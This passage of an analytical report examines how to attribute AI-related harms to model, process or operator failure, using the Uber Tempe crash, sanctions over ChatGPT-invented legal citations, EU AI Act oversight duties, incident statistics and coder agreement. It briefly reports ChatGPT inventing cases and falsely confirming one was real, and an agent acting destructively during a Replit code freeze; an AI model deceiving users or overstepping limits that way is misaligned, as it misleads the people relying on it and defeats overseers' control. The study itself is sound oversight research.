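The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The NTSB's investigators considered whether an attentive operator would have avoided the crash, without assuming that a person could detect Herzberg as early as the radar did. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. At 3.9 seconds, it entered a straight stretch about 243 feet from the point of impact, and Herzberg was now within a driver's normal field of view. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds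 to notice her and start to respond.

Darkness was not an adequate excuse either. Herzberg becomes visible in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the video showed. In a police test, an officer driving slowly towards the spot could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

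The operator told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The records contradict both claims. The tablet had registered no input from her for about 19 minutes, and the television show had been streaming throughout the trip. In the last three minutes she had looked down 23 times.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

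The investigators called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, which may explain why watching television had come to seem safe. But Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention can't explain the distraction, because she started streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road. She chose the distraction in advance, although Uber's rules prohibited phone use and made it grounds for dismissal.

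Uber had good reason to expect this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Its cameras recorded every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. With so few checks, the 18 cases are a minimum, and nobody knows how common phone use was. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

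The NTSB's ranking of the causes does not follow from a but-for test. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking system to avoid radar interference. When Volvo simulated the system with 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, the car avoided her in 17 without any action by a driver and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Still, disabling the system may have been as necessary to the death as the operator's inattention. Uber later changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on, which suggests that it could have resolved the interference earlier.

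The NTSB named the operator in its statement of probable cause, but it addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle agencies, and Uber. It did not recommend that individual operators pay more attention.

Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

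Elish, writing before the NTSB had finished its investigation, questioned whether Uber should have given anyone the safety driver's role. The final evidence supports her doubts about Uber, but not the idea that the operator lacked control. A moral crumple zone requires a person with limited control, and this operator could have braked at any time. Operator failure is the right label for what the operator did but a poor one for the crash as a whole, because it omits the decisions that left one unsupervised person as the last defence, which Reason would call latent conditions.

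### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Lawyers have much more than four seconds to notice that AI has invented the cases they cite. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. In March 2023, his lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz had done the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking it. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find several of the cases. The court ordered copies, and Schwartz and LoDuca filed supposed extracts that ChatGPT had also generated. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

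In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. His finding of bad faith rested heavily on what the lawyers did after the airline raised doubts.

That distinction affects whether "operator error" is the right label. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and Schwartz said he had not realised that it could invent cases. But a lawyer's duty to read a decision before citing it is much older than AI, and he would have had to find these decisions to read them. Even if the first filing was an innocent misunderstanding of the tool, the lawyers could hardly give that explanation for what they did after the warning.

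Priyanka Bajaj, an independent researcher, classifies *Mata* differently in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026). She sorts AI failures into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operational. She places the case under safety and compliance because a tool was used in a high-stakes field without a safeguard to verify its output. In her account, the lawyer's review failed because an invented citation looks just like a real one.

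A program that looked up each citation in a legal database could have stopped the brief before filing, and it would also protect the next careless lawyer. But looking up the invented citations by hand would have exposed them too. Bajaj herself separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known but missing check would have caught. *Mata* fits the second description, and the lawyer was responsible for making the check.

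Her taxonomy also makes any other answer difficult. Each class corresponds to a layer of the system, so that a company can send the problem to the team that owns it, and no class covers a person who neglects a duty. A coder would have to record even a lawyer's extreme recklessness as a gap in the system. It is reasonable to record the missing safeguard as a process failure alongside the operator failure, particularly since the firm's research service gave its lawyers only limited access to federal cases.

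Later courts have had less reason to accept ignorance as an excuse. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers in February 2025 over a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. The lawyer who had drafted it with his firm's in-house AI tool was fined $3,000 and lost his permission to appear in the case. Two colleagues who had signed it without reading it were fined $1,000 each.

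In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama that July, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow had added citations invented by ChatGPT to two motions, although the firm had a policy on AI use. The judge reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but she did not sanction the firm, because it had acted reasonably to prevent such mistakes. Her ruling is close to a finding of operator failure without process failure.

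These rulings are limited evidence of cause. A judge considering sanctions has power over the lawyers who signed the filing, not over the company that built the chatbot, so the ruling does not settle whether the model also failed. The model did fail if its developer meant it to answer such questions.

### Information, time, skill and authority

Both sides of the argument depend on the same facts. Elish objects to blaming people who lacked information or control, and the courts punished lawyers who had both. An investigator can therefore ask four questions about the person at the controls:

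- **Information:** Did the person know, or have a practical way to find out, that something was wrong?
- **Time:** Was there enough time to notice, decide and act?
- **Skill:** Had the person the training and recent practice to do what the situation required?
- **Authority:** Could the person stop or overrule the system, in practice as well as on paper?

If all four answers are yes and the person still did less than the role reasonably required, "operator error" is the right label. If any answer is no, the investigator should ask who was responsible for providing what was missing. That will usually be a deployer or a developer, and the finding becomes a process failure.

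| Case | Information | Time | Skill | Authority | Operator failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island control room | No direct reading of the cooling water | Little at first, amid many alarms | Unclear | Limited | Doubtful |
| Air France 447 | Yes, but the stall warnings were misleading | About four minutes | Weakened by lack of practice | Yes | Partly at most |
| Therac-25 | No; the display indicated that no dose had been delivered | Not relevant without a warning | Yes | Not relevant without a warning | No |
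| Tempe | A clear view of the road, and training on jaywalkers | Two to four seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Yes, by looking up the cases | Weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The missed scan | Only if she knew that unflagged scans can show bleeds | Only if staffing allowed a full reading | Yes | Yes | Depends on the first two answers |

In the Tempe entry, the operator had about one second left when she looked up, which was too little, but only because she had not been watching. An investigator should therefore also assess each condition as if the operator had carried out her earlier duties. Without this rule, an operator who neglected the job for long enough could avoid the label.

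The opposite mistake is to compare the operator with an ideal person who never tires. A brief lapse after hours of uneventful monitoring is ordinary human performance, and people cannot meet a standard that allows none. A useful test is whether a competent colleague in the same seat, on the same shift, would probably have done the same. If most would, replacing the operator will not prevent a repeat. Applying this test requires evidence of how operators ordinarily work, such as the camera recordings that Uber seldom reviewed.

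Accident records alone will make operators look worse than they are, because they omit the accidents operators prevent. For example, when an operator brakes for a pedestrian the software has misclassified, there is no accident to investigate. *The ironies of human factors* argues that human variability is an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual safety measures would work.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

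The European Union's AI Act turns much of this test into duties for organisations. Article 14, which does not yet apply, will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

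These provisions cover information, skill and authority. They do not explicitly mention time, although oversight can hardly be effective if the overseer has no time to act. A hospital could train its radiologists well and let them overrule the model, but still give them too many scans to read in full. A regulator would then have to argue that the oversight was ineffective, or that the hospital had not given the radiologists the necessary support.

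Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness will not be enough, since doctors who had learned to question AI output still did worse when it was wrong. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. This protects people only if the second reviewer checks the evidence instead of trusting the first.

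The duties fall on developers and deployers, not on the overseer. If a company gives someone a stop button without training them to know when to press it, the company has failed in its duty, and its records of training, staffing and permissions should show this. If the company has met every duty and the overseer still doesn't monitor the system, the same records will support a finding of operator failure.

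## How often does each kind occur, and how reliable are the counts?

The best available counts of failures by cause come from financial supervision, medical-device reporting and cloud computing, but none divides AI failures into model, process and operator failures. Before using a count, a reader needs to know which events it covers, which causes the people classifying the events could choose from, and whether they could choose more than one cause per event.

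### Technology incidents in EU finance

The largest count comes from the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets. It covers 3,383 major information and communication technology (ICT) incidents in 2025 at banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms in the EU. The figures don't separate out incidents that involved AI, so a failed payment server counts the same as a faulty credit model.

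After investigating an incident, a firm selects one or more root causes from a list of five. Firms selected system failure for 50% of incidents, an external event for 32%, process failure for 19% and human error for 12%. The fifth option is malicious action.

Even excluding malicious action, these shares add up to 113%, because an incident with two causes counts under both. For example, if ten firms each reported one incident, and all selected system failure and one also selected human error, the shares would be 100% and 10%.

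The total also shows that firms seldom chose more than one cause. Firms classed 10% of incidents as cybersecurity-related, so malicious action probably adds about ten points to the total. The average would then be about 1.2 causes per incident, and at most about a quarter of incidents could have more than one recorded. The nuclear-plant analysts whom Reason cited found more than two per event. Bank outages may have simpler causes, but some firms probably also left causes out. On a separate question about the type of incident, the European Supervisory Authorities suspect that firms did not always select every option that applied. The 12% is therefore the share of incidents in which a firm reported human error, and human error may have contributed to more.

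The authorities counted firms' reports, not separate events. On 27 February 2025 a storage component failed in TARGET, the group of systems through which euro-area banks settle payments, and its main payment service stopped for about ten hours. Every firm that suffered a major incident as a result had to file its own report. The central banks that run TARGET traced the outage to faulty hardware, but a commercial bank that couldn't make payments could reasonably select "external event", so a single hardware failure can add many external events to the total.

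Incidents recorded as external events can include mistakes by suppliers. Failures at third parties, such as software providers, accounted for 29% of incidents. If a supplier skipped a test, or one of its engineers entered the wrong command, its customers could record the resulting failure as an external event. Process failure and human error may therefore cause a larger share of incidents across the financial system than is recorded.

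About 15% of the incidents that firms first reported in 2025 are missing from the counts because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. If complicated failures take longer to investigate, the missing incidents would tend to have more causes than the rest.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI. About 91% were labeled "malfunction" and 9% "injury", and two reports were labeled "death".

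These labels can't show whether a device or a person was at fault. Two describe a consequence, and none describes a mistake by the user. A DarioHealth glucose monitor, which shows users their blood sugar through a phone app, accounts for 275 of the reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions. According to Babic and colleagues, the written descriptions in many of those 231 reports attributed the problem to the user. One user had used an expired cartridge of test strips, and another accepted that the mistake was his.

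Babic and colleagues do not give the number of user errors. Of the 943 reports, 857 are labelled as malfunctions. If all 231 of the monitor's malfunctions were really user errors, 626 malfunctions would remain, or 66% of all reports. So even if every other label is correct, the true share of malfunctions could be anywhere from 66% to 91%. One product can make this much difference because two products account for most of the reports.

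The other labels can mislead too. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a test for heart disease, and later suffered serious chest pain. A scan showed the result was wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the wrong result to an analyst's mistake, not to its software. Neither of the two reports labelled "death" contains any sign that the device contributed to the death.

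Counting user errors may understate their importance. Babic and colleagues cite an earlier study of MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors and the way people apply AI devices in practice were particularly likely to cause harm. The reporting rules could explain part of this. Manufacturers must report a harmless malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A user's harmless mistake with a working device is less likely to be reported, so the user errors in the database will tend to be harmful ones.

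Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The researchers combined MAUDE reports with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries and recorded every type of problem mentioned at least once for each device, so a device could count under several types.

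Twelve of the recalled devices had usage problems, meaning that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. Eleven had software problems and ten had problems with their output. Manufacturers recalled 39% of the devices with a usage problem (12 of 31), compared with 4% of those without one (31 of 872). After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that usage problems multiplied the rate of recall by 3.33. The 95% interval is 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a tenfold increase.

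Ren and colleagues conclude that use-related deviations were the most common trigger for recalls. Their method cannot establish this, because they recorded whether anyone had reported a usage problem with a recalled device, not why the manufacturer recalled it. Also, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no reports or notices in either source, so the comparison between types of problem depends on the other 21.

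Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 85 (75%) to software. They counted recalls rather than devices, so one device with 27 recalls counted 27 times. They had no category for usage problems, and they classified one recall for insufficient documentation of quality procedures as a software problem, although that is a process failure by the manufacturer.

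The two studies can classify the same device's problem differently and both be right. Lin and colleagues list a recall over a misleading display as a software issue. If doctors misread such a display, a coder using Ren and colleagues' categories could record a usage problem, a software problem or both.

### AI services

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, by Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu of Microsoft (2025), classifies all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a cloud platform that runs AI models for customers. Inference means running a trained model to answer a request.

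| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that runs the model | 94 | 60% | Requests that take too long and time out |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Misconfigured templates for deploying models |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing headers, the data that accompany a request |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems while rolling out a change |

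Hardly any of these incidents are model failures in the sense used here. They mostly concern whether the service responded at all, and 74% of them produced the general error code for a server fault, which a fluent but false answer would not trigger. Only about five incidents involved invalid outputs, and Ranganathan and colleagues traced those to misconfiguration.

Process failures are easier to find, but they are spread across the table. Someone set the wrong templates and headers, and no check caught them. An analyst who counted the template faults, the header faults and the six operational incidents as process failures would get about 22% instead of 4%. Another analyst might call the header faults integration failures. Timeouts and exhausted resources make up more than two thirds of the engine failures, and some of these would also be process failures if the company had planned too little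 capacity.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied systems that combine several components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a model that writes answers from them. They collected 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. They classified each by the place where it began:

- retrieval of documents (38 incidents)
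- generation of the answer (31)
- use of outside tools (29)
- orchestration, or coordination of the components (28)
- integration, meaning mismatched data formats and similar faults between components (24)

In one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new model for comparing texts, but nobody updated the model that processed users' questions to match. The system gave fluent answers based on irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. Paul and Nandy count this as a retrieval failure. It is also a process failure, because the company updated only one of two models that had to match and did not check the result.

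They state that organisational failures, such as too few staff on call, are outside their scope, so the absence of such failures from their list is not a finding. They also left out incidents with external causes, such as cloud outages, unless the AI system's design had made the effects worse. They cite a study of 705 failures reported by users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, which attributed 45.7% to environment and infrastructure.

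### What the counts can record

| Count | Unit | Where a model failure goes | Where a process failure goes | Where an operator failure goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Supervisory Authorities | Each affected firm's report | System failure | Process failure, or external event if it happened at a supplier | Human error, together with mistakes by other staff |
| Babic and colleagues | Report to the FDA | Malfunction, injury or death | No separate place | No separate place |
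| Ren and colleagues | Device | Output or software | Partly under labelling or manufacturing | Usage |
| Lin and colleagues | Recall | Software | No separate place | No separate place |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Incident | Invalid outputs, under model configuration | Operations, and parts of the other categories | No separate place |
| Paul and Nandy | Incident | Mostly generation | Outside the scope | No separate place |

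These differences mean the studies' figures can't be averaged. Human error has a share of 12% in EU finance and none in the two studies of AI services, but only the financial firms could select it. The counts also don't support a ranking of the three kinds of failure for AI in general, though they do support the narrower conclusion that severe incidents in cloud AI services often begin in the ordinary software and hardware around the model.

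### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

A count by cause is reliable if independent coders, working from the same records, would choose the same labels. The simplest measure is the share of incidents on which two coders agree. But coders who guessed would also agree sometimes, especially if both used one label very often, so Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

In a constructed example, Coders A and B each label the same 100 incidents.

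| | B: model | B: process | B: operator | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: model | 40 | 7 | 3 | 50 |
| A: process | 7 | 18 | 5 | 30 |
| A: operator | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| B's total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The coders agree on the 70 incidents along the diagonal (40 + 18 + 12), so raw agreement is 70%. Each coder chose "model" for 50% of incidents, "process" for 30% and "operator" for 20%. If both had assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would both have chosen "model" for 25% of incidents (0.5 × 0.5), "process" for 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and "operator" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Agreement expected by chance is therefore 38%.

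Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.32 / 0.62 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These coders' agreement was about halfway between the two.

Both coders count 50 model failures, 30 process failures and 20 operator failures, but they disagree about how to classify 30 of the incidents. Comparing only the totals would hide this disagreement, which is worst for the smaller categories. At least one coder chose "operator" for 28 incidents, but both did so for only 12. This might not matter for an annual summary, but it would matter a great deal to an operator facing discipline, because the classification could depend on which coder had read the file.

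Researchers don't agree on how high kappa should be. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, a study of errors associated with surgical deaths, reports that reviewers agreed on 84.9% of cases overall and describes the corresponding kappa of 0.69 as moderate. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues obtained a kappa of about 0.64 with HFACS, the four-level scheme from aviation, and called it substantially reliable.

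### Agreement about AI incidents

Kappa was high in both studies of AI services. To test their labels, Ranganathan and colleagues had 31 randomly chosen incidents labelled a second time. They report agreement of about 90% and a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00. With so few incidents, one label can change kappa noticeably. If the 31 had the same mix of categories as the full set, 29 matches would give a kappa of 0.89 and 28 would give 0.83.

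One of their rules probably made agreement easier. When an incident had several contributing factors, coders chose whichever appeared earliest in the incident summary. Two people who read the same summary should usually find the same factor first, so the rule produces consistent labels. But it makes the label depend on how somebody wrote the summary. Consider two accurate summaries of the missed scan:

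- "The model did not flag a small bleed, and the radiologist later reported the scan as normal."
- "The radiologist reported a scan as normal after the model had not flagged a small bleed."

Under the rule, the first summary describes a model failure and the second an operator failure, and neither mentions the hospital's queue rule. Coders could agree perfectly on how to label either summary and still be wrong about what caused the harm. Kappa measures consistency between coders, so checking whether their labels are correct requires better evidence than the summary.

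Paul and Nandy report a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling the coders' answers. Coders who have discussed their disagreements usually agree more than coders who have only been given the same instructions, so other researchers should expect a lower figure. Neither study tested whether coders could consistently separate a technical cause from an organisational one.

A high kappa may also measure agreement on something other than causes. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers reached a kappa of 0.95 when classifying incidents by type, but only one researcher coded each report for contributing factors. The team discussed unclear cases every week, but the 0.95 doesn't measure how consistently it coded causes.

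### The dispute over HFACS

Researchers have tested HFACS repeatedly but disagree about its reliability. Cohen and the designers of HFACS, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2015) and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that only six of the 14 studies had specifically examined agreement between coders, and that five of those six had found HFACS unreliable.

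Much of the dispute concerns three studies of a US Department of Defense version, which adds nearly 150 detailed codes to the scheme's broader categories. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (*Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*) asked 22 military officers to code an interview with a person involved in an aviation incident. O'Connor and Walker (*Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, 2011) divided 204 student safety officers into 30 groups and gave each group evidence about a simulated accident.

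The review listed all three studies as reliable because overall agreement between their coders was acceptable. But by the studies' own explanation, which Burnham quoted, most of that agreement came from coders rejecting codes that clearly did not apply.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two coders each select five of 149 codes and have only one in common. They agree on that code and on the 140 that neither selected, so their raw agreement is 141 out of 149, or 95%. But they share only one of the nine codes that at least one of them selected. Kappa for the same choices is about 0.17.

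In his reply to Burnham, Shappell argued that the detailed codes were local additions and not part of HFACS. He is right that poor agreement on them doesn't prove that the original categories are unreliable. But Burnham had also considered the evidence without the military version. That left three dedicated studies, two of which found HFACS unreliable, while the third had only two coders. The Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the military version was unreliable. Shappell thought cutting the number of codes would have been wiser.

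The most favourable evidence comes from a larger test, reported in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). In it, 125 safety professionals recruited at two-day training workshops sorted 95 causes of real industrial accidents into the 19 original categories. They agreed well with one another and with their own answers two weeks later. Ergai's 2013 dissertation of the same title also found the scheme reasonably reliable overall, although five categories fell below the minimum for acceptable agreement.

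Those participants received a list of causes already extracted from the accident reports. An investigator has to identify the causes before classifying them, and Shappell listed this two-step task as one possible reason for low agreement in other studies. Two coders may agree that a skipped test is a process failure and still disagree about whether it contributed to the incident.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study of military air traffic control, both controllers and human-factors specialists showed low agreement at the HFACS category level.

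Fewer and broader categories may help coders agree. In *Getting the whole story*, a study of patients' complaints and staff reports about unsafe care, two coders scored 0.69 for broad domains of patient reports and 0.55 for narrower problem categories, on a measure of agreement similar to kappa. Model, process and operator failure are broad categories, so coders might agree on them more often than on 19 categories or 149 codes. But the boundary between them often depends on a fact missing from the records, such as whether the radiologist had time for a full reading, and training the coders cannot supply it.

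### Missing failures and interested reporters

Incident counts depend on somebody noticing a failure and having a reason to report it. In Paul and Nandy's collection, 51% of incidents involved systems that kept producing wrong or degraded output while passing every automatic health check. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Some are probably never detected, so incident counts are likely to understate wrong outputs relative to outages.

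A report about one patient can miss a model failure. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly miscalibrated, but no single result proves it, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. Discovering the failure requires comparing many predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

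Users may also stop relying on a poor tool without telling anyone. Doctors who find that a model for sorting emergency patients doesn't help may ignore it. Nobody has to report that, since the tool hasn't injured anyone or obviously malfunctioned.

The number of reports also does not measure how dangerous a device is. MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. A manufacturer with many reports may have an unsafe product, a popular one, or staff who are diligent about reporting. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a system for monitoring patients remotely, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Collections of press reports, such as the one Wang and colleagues used for AI agents, have a similar problem.

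People who report a failure often have an interest in how it is classified. A bank that selects "external event" directs attention to its supplier. Engineers describing an outage of their own service have reason to emphasise a technical fault over a decision by their managers. Manufacturers can blame a customer, although the FDA's form may still lead them to file the event as a malfunction.

The same problem affects the glucose monitor. The evidence that many of its 231 "malfunctions" were user errors comes from reports by the manufacturer, DarioHealth, about its own product. In one report, DarioHealth wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff and that it had too little information to investigate. A user who applied an expired strip may have ignored a clear date on the packet, or the date may have been hard to find. Only the first would be an operator failure in the sense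 used here.

Comparing how manufacturers, hospitals and patients label similar events could reveal such bias, but the public data make this difficult. Of the 943 reports, 30% omit the reporter's occupation, 32% omit the date of the event, and none gives the location.

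## How does the diagnosis shape the choice of controls?

After finding a cause, investigators still have to recommend a change that makes a repeat less likely. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET at Georgetown University, reviewed entries in the AI Incident Database, found six routes to harm, and concluded that no single approach to prevention would cover them all. Each kind of failure has its usual controls, but the people who can put them in place are often not the people whose conduct the failure label describes.

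### Controls and their owners

| Failure | Control | What it does | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Testing | Finds errors before they reach anyone | Developer before release, deployer before use |
| Model | Retraining | Makes the errors rarer | Developer |
| Model | Restricted use | Keeps the model away from tasks it does badly | Deployer |
| Process | Change approval | Lets a second person stop a bad change | The manager responsible for the live system |
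| Process | Permission limits | Caps the damage a wrong action can do | Deployer's IT or security team |
| Process | Staged release | Exposes a few users to a new version before the rest | Whoever releases the version |
| Process | Monitoring | Finds failures that the tests missed | Deployer, and the developer for faults that affect many customers |
| Operator | Interface design | Shows the operator what they need in order to judge an output | Developer, or whoever builds the screen |
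| Operator | Workload | Leaves time to check | The operator's manager |
| Operator | Training | Teaches the operator how the system goes wrong | Deployer |
| Operator | Authority to stop | Lets the operator intervene without asking first or being punished later | Deployer's senior management |

Operators can't put any of the four controls for operator failure in place themselves. A radiologist can decide to read more carefully, but she can't redesign the worklist or hire a colleague.

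A deployer faces a similar limit with model failure. A hospital that bought its scan model usually can't retrain it, so it has to restrict the model's use, monitor its results or press the supplier for a better version. The hospital then has to test the new version. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that test results apply to one exact configuration and may no longer hold once someone changes the model, a prompt or a tool. Retraining therefore also calls for staged release and monitoring.

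Process controls can also limit the damage from a model failure that nobody knows how to fix. Narrow permissions can make a destructive command fail, even though they don't make the agent less likely to choose it. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an "untrusted service account" (an account that software uses to log in). Someone then has to turn that description into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. The code freeze at Replit lacked such permissions and checks.

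Integration failures easily end up without an owner, because each team looks after its own side of the connection. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) proposes naming a person responsible for each connection between teams, as well as for each component. Iyer's example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that averaged people's income over a longer period and treated the average as what they had earned in each fortnight. It raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. An average can be accurate and still be the wrong number to send to a debt-recovery system, so someone responsible only for the calculation might have found nothing to correct.

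Iyer acknowledges that Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no trained model. She tested her proposal on constructed scenarios, not on working teams, so its main support is her argument.

### Why retraining staff is a weak answer to a design fault

The US Department of Veterans Affairs first developed the standard way hospitals rank corrective actions. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, stronger actions change equipment or remove steps from a process. Weaker ones include training, new policies, warnings and double checks, which work only if people remember them and have time to carry them out.

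The tool illustrates the ranking with a patient whose chest X-ray needed follow-up. The hospital sent her home, her own doctor never learned of the result, and she came back a year later with advanced lung cancer. A weaker action would be to update the policy on communicating test results. An intermediate one would be to explain the need for follow-up to every X-ray patient and give them written contact details. The stronger action is to have the discharge document flag such results automatically and require the doctor to acknowledge them.

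Retraining does little to address a design fault because it leaves the fault in place. Suppose the hospital responds to the missed scan with a course on the bleeds that the model overlooks. The worklist will still send unflagged scans to the end of the queue, and the radiologist will still reach them late in the day with little time left. The course also has to be repeated for every new colleague, while a corrected queue rule protects patients whoever is on duty. Some people fail even though they need no teaching. The Uber operator in Tempe was already barred from using a phone, and another lesson on that rule would not have provided a supervisor to check that she followed it.

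Training is the right response when people lack knowledge, for instance when a hospital introduces a tool nobody has used before. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement accepts that weaker actions are often necessary to establish skills and expectations, but considers them unlikely to sustain an improvement on their own. The *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* from the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, therefore call for at least one stronger or intermediate action for each root cause.

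Hospitals still often choose weaker actions. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2*, a study of one academic medical centre, followed 148 corrective actions that staff proposed after 67 safety events in 2020 and 2021. The researchers rated 57% of the actions as weak, 24% as intermediate and 10% as strong, and lacked the information to rate the rest. Staff completed nearly 98% of the weak actions, compared with 81% of the intermediate ones. A likely reason is that weaker actions are easier to carry out. The *Action hierarchy tool* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, notes that changes to a system can be harder to engineer than changes aimed at people.

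These ratings describe the type of action a hospital took, not how many repeat incidents it prevented, and the ranking needs care when applied to AI. The stronger action in the X-ray example is an automatic flag, but a doctor who gets used to such flags may assume that an unflagged result is normal. Automation bias contributed to the missed scan in this way. Double checks also vary in strength. Amazon's peer-review rule after the Kiro outage would be hard to skip if software blocked any change without a second approval.

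### Comparing two repairs at the hospital

Suppose the hospital can afford either a better model or a change in how its radiologists work. In this hypothetical example, the model misses 500 of 10,000 urgent scans. A radiologist who reads every scan independently catches 80% of those 500, while one who relies on the model's flags catches only 40%.

The number of urgent scans that both the model and the radiologist miss is

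missed by both = model's misses × share of them that the radiologist fails to catch

| Situation | Model's misses | Radiologist catches | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists rely on the flag | 500 | 40% | 300 |
| The developer halves the model's misses | 250 | 40% | 150 |
| The hospital restores independent reading | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| Both changes | 250 | 80% | 50 |

Independent reading prevents more misses than repairing the model does, even though all 300 of the original misses involve a model failure. The number of misses is the product of two factors, so the better change is the one that reduces its factor by the larger proportion. Repairing the model halves the first factor, the model's own misses, while independent reading cuts the second by two thirds, from 60% to 20%.

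The ranking reverses if any one of these numbers changes enough:

- If the developer removes more than two thirds of the model's misses, the better model wins. With 150 misses left, radiologists who rely on the flag would overlook 90.
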